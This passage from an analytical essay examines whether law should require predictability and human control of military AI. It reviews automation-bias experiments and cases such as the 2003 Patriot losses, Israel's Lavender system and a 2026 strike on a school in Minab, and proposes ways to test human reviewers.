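Singapore's delegate said in the debate on human control that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". On this account, people assess a weapon by its normal, intended or expected use. The standard cannot be perfect prediction, because no commander can foresee every effect of even an ordinary shell. But weapon B is hard to assess this way. Its normal use harms nobody, yet a commander who has read its record can anticipate a disaster about once in 100 attacks. Anticipation in the legal sense ought to include known risks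 of that kind, even if nobody can predict which attack will go wrong.

### Whether predictability matters for its own sake

Predictability is valuable because it lets people avoid harm and make the judgments that the law requires. A weapon that attacked every ambulance it detected would be predictable, but that would not make it acceptable. Predictability is therefore a means to lawful use, not a separate value as dignity is supposed to be.

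A rule about a means can still change what people may do. Suppose an officer must decide in January whether to launch a weapon tested only in summer. The officer asks everyone who might know how it behaves in snow and learns almost nothing. On Israel's reading, IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm on the available information. The officer has made that effort and might lawfully launch the weapon. On the Swiss and Utrecht reading, someone who cannot foresee the effects cannot comply with the law, so the officer has to wait.

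A predictability requirement would settle that disagreement in favour of waiting. On the first reading, it would add a duty, and on the second, it would make an existing duty explicit. States could reach nearly the same result without the word "predictable" by prohibiting the use of a weapon in conditions where nobody has tested it.

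## What experiments and battlefield reports show about human supervision

Armies test weapons before fielding them, but they have far less evidence about how well people supervise those weapons. The duties in existing humanitarian law assume that somebody judges whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive. They don't specify how long that person must look, what information is needed, or how many judgments one person may make in a day.

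In a piece on the Australian Army's forum The Cove, the reader plays a commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. The strike goes well, but nobody has written down what the commander should check. The commander has to invent a procedure, and the next commander might invent a worse one. Supporters of a human control requirement fear that people in this position will approve whatever a machine proposes, and researchers have begun to test whether they do.

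### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such advice even when it is good.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of the ten, an adviser described as an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch. People switched 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude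 that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the differences are modest, and switching was often correct.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguished the effects of good and bad AI advice. They ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. When only trials with a wrong AI answer were counted, the estimates were 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

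Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. That conclusion looks doubtful because the percentage seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed an answer the cadet already had right, and keeping a correct answer isn't rejecting advice. The cadets received AI advice in roughly 519 of the easier trials, and the 44% figure is based on 516 trials.

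*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In a simulated drone mission, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. After a disagreement, accuracy fell from an initial 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. Because the advice was random, a person who is initially right 65% of the time and gives way at every disagreement will be right in only 35%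 of those cases, and in half of all cases.

The gap probably arose largely because the cadets could compare the aircraft with the guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of a symbol. Those who gave way had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, and it can be reasonable to defer to an adviser who seems competent when you are that unsure. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion is in much the same position, so requiring the officer's approval achieves little unless the officer also has independent information.

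### Soldiers who distrust or ignore the machine

Other military experiments have found no automation bias. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed video clips to 81 Australian trainee officers operating a simulated remote gun. A stranger appeared, holding a weapon or something harmless such as a camera, and the trainees decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels imitating image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a significant difference to their decisions. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, and the trainees could see the stranger for themselves. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

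A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information closed the gap.

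This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to computers. It is weaker evidence that they supervise well, because someone who approves nearly everything, whether the intelligence came from a person or a computer, also shows no automation bias. More detail also made participants as willing to trust the AI as a human analyst, which is an improvement only if the AI is equally reliable.

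Research outside the military has found similar results. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the studies reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent among experts doing tasks close to their real work.

Critics of current practice are more pessimistic. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) claims that supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions", and Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) blames speed, confident-looking outputs and screens that hide where the data came from. The experiments can't rule this out. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show how an officer behaves eleven hours into a shift, after approving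 two hundred targets without finding a mistake.

That officer may well have stopped looking. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one system is wrong 10% of the time and an alert supervisor catches half its mistakes, while another is wrong 1% of the time and its bored supervisor catches none. The second pair makes a fifth as many mistakes as the first, but its supervisor does nothing to reduce them.

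### The Patriot losses of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system can launch missiles by itself in automatic mode, so it is closer to an autonomous weapon than is software that only recommends targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to failures in tracking and in the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad and that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

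The crews probably breached none of the three duties, which exist mainly to protect civilians, not allied airmen. A rule requiring human supervision would not have helped, because people were already supervising the weapon. Training crews to recognise false alarms might have helped. Armies have an incentive to provide that training without a treaty, since the victims were on their own side.

Human judgment can also fail. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The duty to verify targets already applied, and giving the crew more control over the weapon would not have saved the passengers.

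### Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the best-known account of hasty approval. In it, six unnamed intelligence officers described Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Officers recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army had reportedly adopted the system after checking a sample of several hundred selections and finding about 10% of them wrong. Later accounts, including Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), repeat both figures but do not independently confirm them.

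The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* adds that only a commander in the Israeli military can make the final decision to use force. This is consistent with the officers' accounts, because a commander can make that decision in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting in the Washington Post, think the account of operators having only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept.

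If the officers' account is right and the error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is a man catches only the women among those wrongly marked. Spending an hour on each file would have taken 37,000 hours, or about 46 eight-hour days for a hundred officers. That is a lot of work, but many of the reported strikes hit people in their homes rather than during a firefight, so longer checks were probably feasible for many of them. On these facts, the army breached its duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. Its lawyers could answer that the law sets no minimum time for checks and no required level of certainty, and that human analysts make mistakes too.

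A rule that a person must approve each target would have changed nothing, because a person already approved each one. A rule requiring a second, independent source for each name might have prevented some of the mistakes. Neither rule would have affected another reported policy, which accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking fighter, because even an officer who had studied the file for an hour would have worked under the same allowance. If Kahn and colleagues are right, neither rule would have affected the confidence threshold either, because senior commanders set it and even a careful operator would have applied it.

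Shereshevsky worries more about strikes that are lawful. In his illustration, human analysts might find a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate fifty in a day. In the past, a shortage of known targets kept destruction well below the legal limit. Requiring careful human review would restore some of that restraint, but only as a side effect of slowing the work down. Shereshevsky suggests limiting the harm directly, for example by presuming AI-assisted strikes illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

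### The Minab school strike

In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that it gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. In earlier use, twenty people with Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war.

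On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles struck a primary school in Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission attributed the attack to the United States and found grounds to believe it was a war crime. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, had reported in March that an American "targeting error" was to blame. Iran's foreign minister called the attack calculated. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. As of September, the military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

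AI's role is also disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter that relays Bloomberg's findings. Palantir, which makes Maven's software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision.

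An earlier Bloomberg report suggests that an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the supposed naval site was a school, according to *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a forum repost of a Russian outlet's summary. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official strike-planning database, so the correction never reached commanders.

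If that is accurate, the United States probably breached the duty to verify targets, whoever is personally to blame. The target was a fixed building, and the United States had years to recheck it and a large say in when the war began. The commander may be excused on the ground that relying on the official database was reasonable, but that is a poor defence for the government, which ran both databases.

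A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered this strike, because planners had chosen a specific building and the GGE's definition excludes systems used that way. The strike would apparently have satisfied even a broader rule on human approval. A recent photograph or a link between the two databases would have been more useful. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could well help, since software can compare thousands of target entries with newer images faster than analysts can, but someone still has to act on the discrepancies.

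### From advisers to autonomous weapons

Lavender and Maven advise people, and no strike happens until somebody approves it. A supervised autonomous weapon attacks unless somebody stops it, so if the supervising officer falls asleep, every attack goes ahead. The main risk for someone with such a veto is an error of omission, in which people fail to act because no alarm sounded. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. The advice experiments may therefore understate the danger of supervised autonomous weapons.

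When nobody supervises a weapon after launch, any automation bias affects the planning. An officer who sends a munition to hunt radars over a farming district may rely on software to estimate where civilians are, and may have no way to check the estimate. The Minab failure, in which an old database entry listed a school as a naval site, could easily recur in this kind of planning. An outdated entry could list an inhabited valley as empty, and the officer would then draw the munition's search area in the wrong place.

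### A missing standard or an unenforced one

One interpretation of these cases is that the law already set an adequate standard and armies did not follow it. Minab is the strongest evidence for this, because checking whether a fixed building is a school is among the most basic forms of verification. A new treaty would do little about a government that breaches an existing duty and then withholds the results of its inquiry. War on the Rocks (2026) similarly attributes the failure to institutions, arguing that doctrine and command climate determine whether officers exercise judgment or treat it as a delay.

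The other interpretation is that the law required judgment but never specified what that judgment must involve. Lavender fits this interpretation better. An army that decides to attack hundreds of targets a day can claim that longer checks are not feasible, even though it chose that pace. The Lieber Institute piece, which is fairly favorable to the American preference for flexible standards, warns that such standards can lead to oversight in name only when targets arrive in overwhelming numbers, and it recommends minimum review procedures.

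The two interpretations overlap, because a vague duty is also harder to enforce. An investigator trying to show that an officer did not take "all feasible" precautions has to reconstruct the whole situation. If a rule prohibited approving a strike on a building without an image from the past month, the investigator could check the image's date. Such a rule wouldn't compel a government to publish the findings, but it would leave much less to argue about.

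A badly drafted control rule would lack this advantage. If a treaty required only human approval, an officer could comply by approving strikes without reading the files. If it set a five-minute minimum for review, the officer could open each file and let the time pass. Under the GGE's draft of May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states were to mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", so an army could again argue that it had done what it could.

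Armies could measure supervision directly, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage scans to test screeners. An army could add a hundred false targets a month to its officers' lists during exercises, or to live lists with a block on striking them. If the officers approved sixty, their commander would know that the review was not working, however long they spent on the average file. A treaty could require such tests and set a minimum catch rate, although states would have to agree on how hard the false targets should be to spot.
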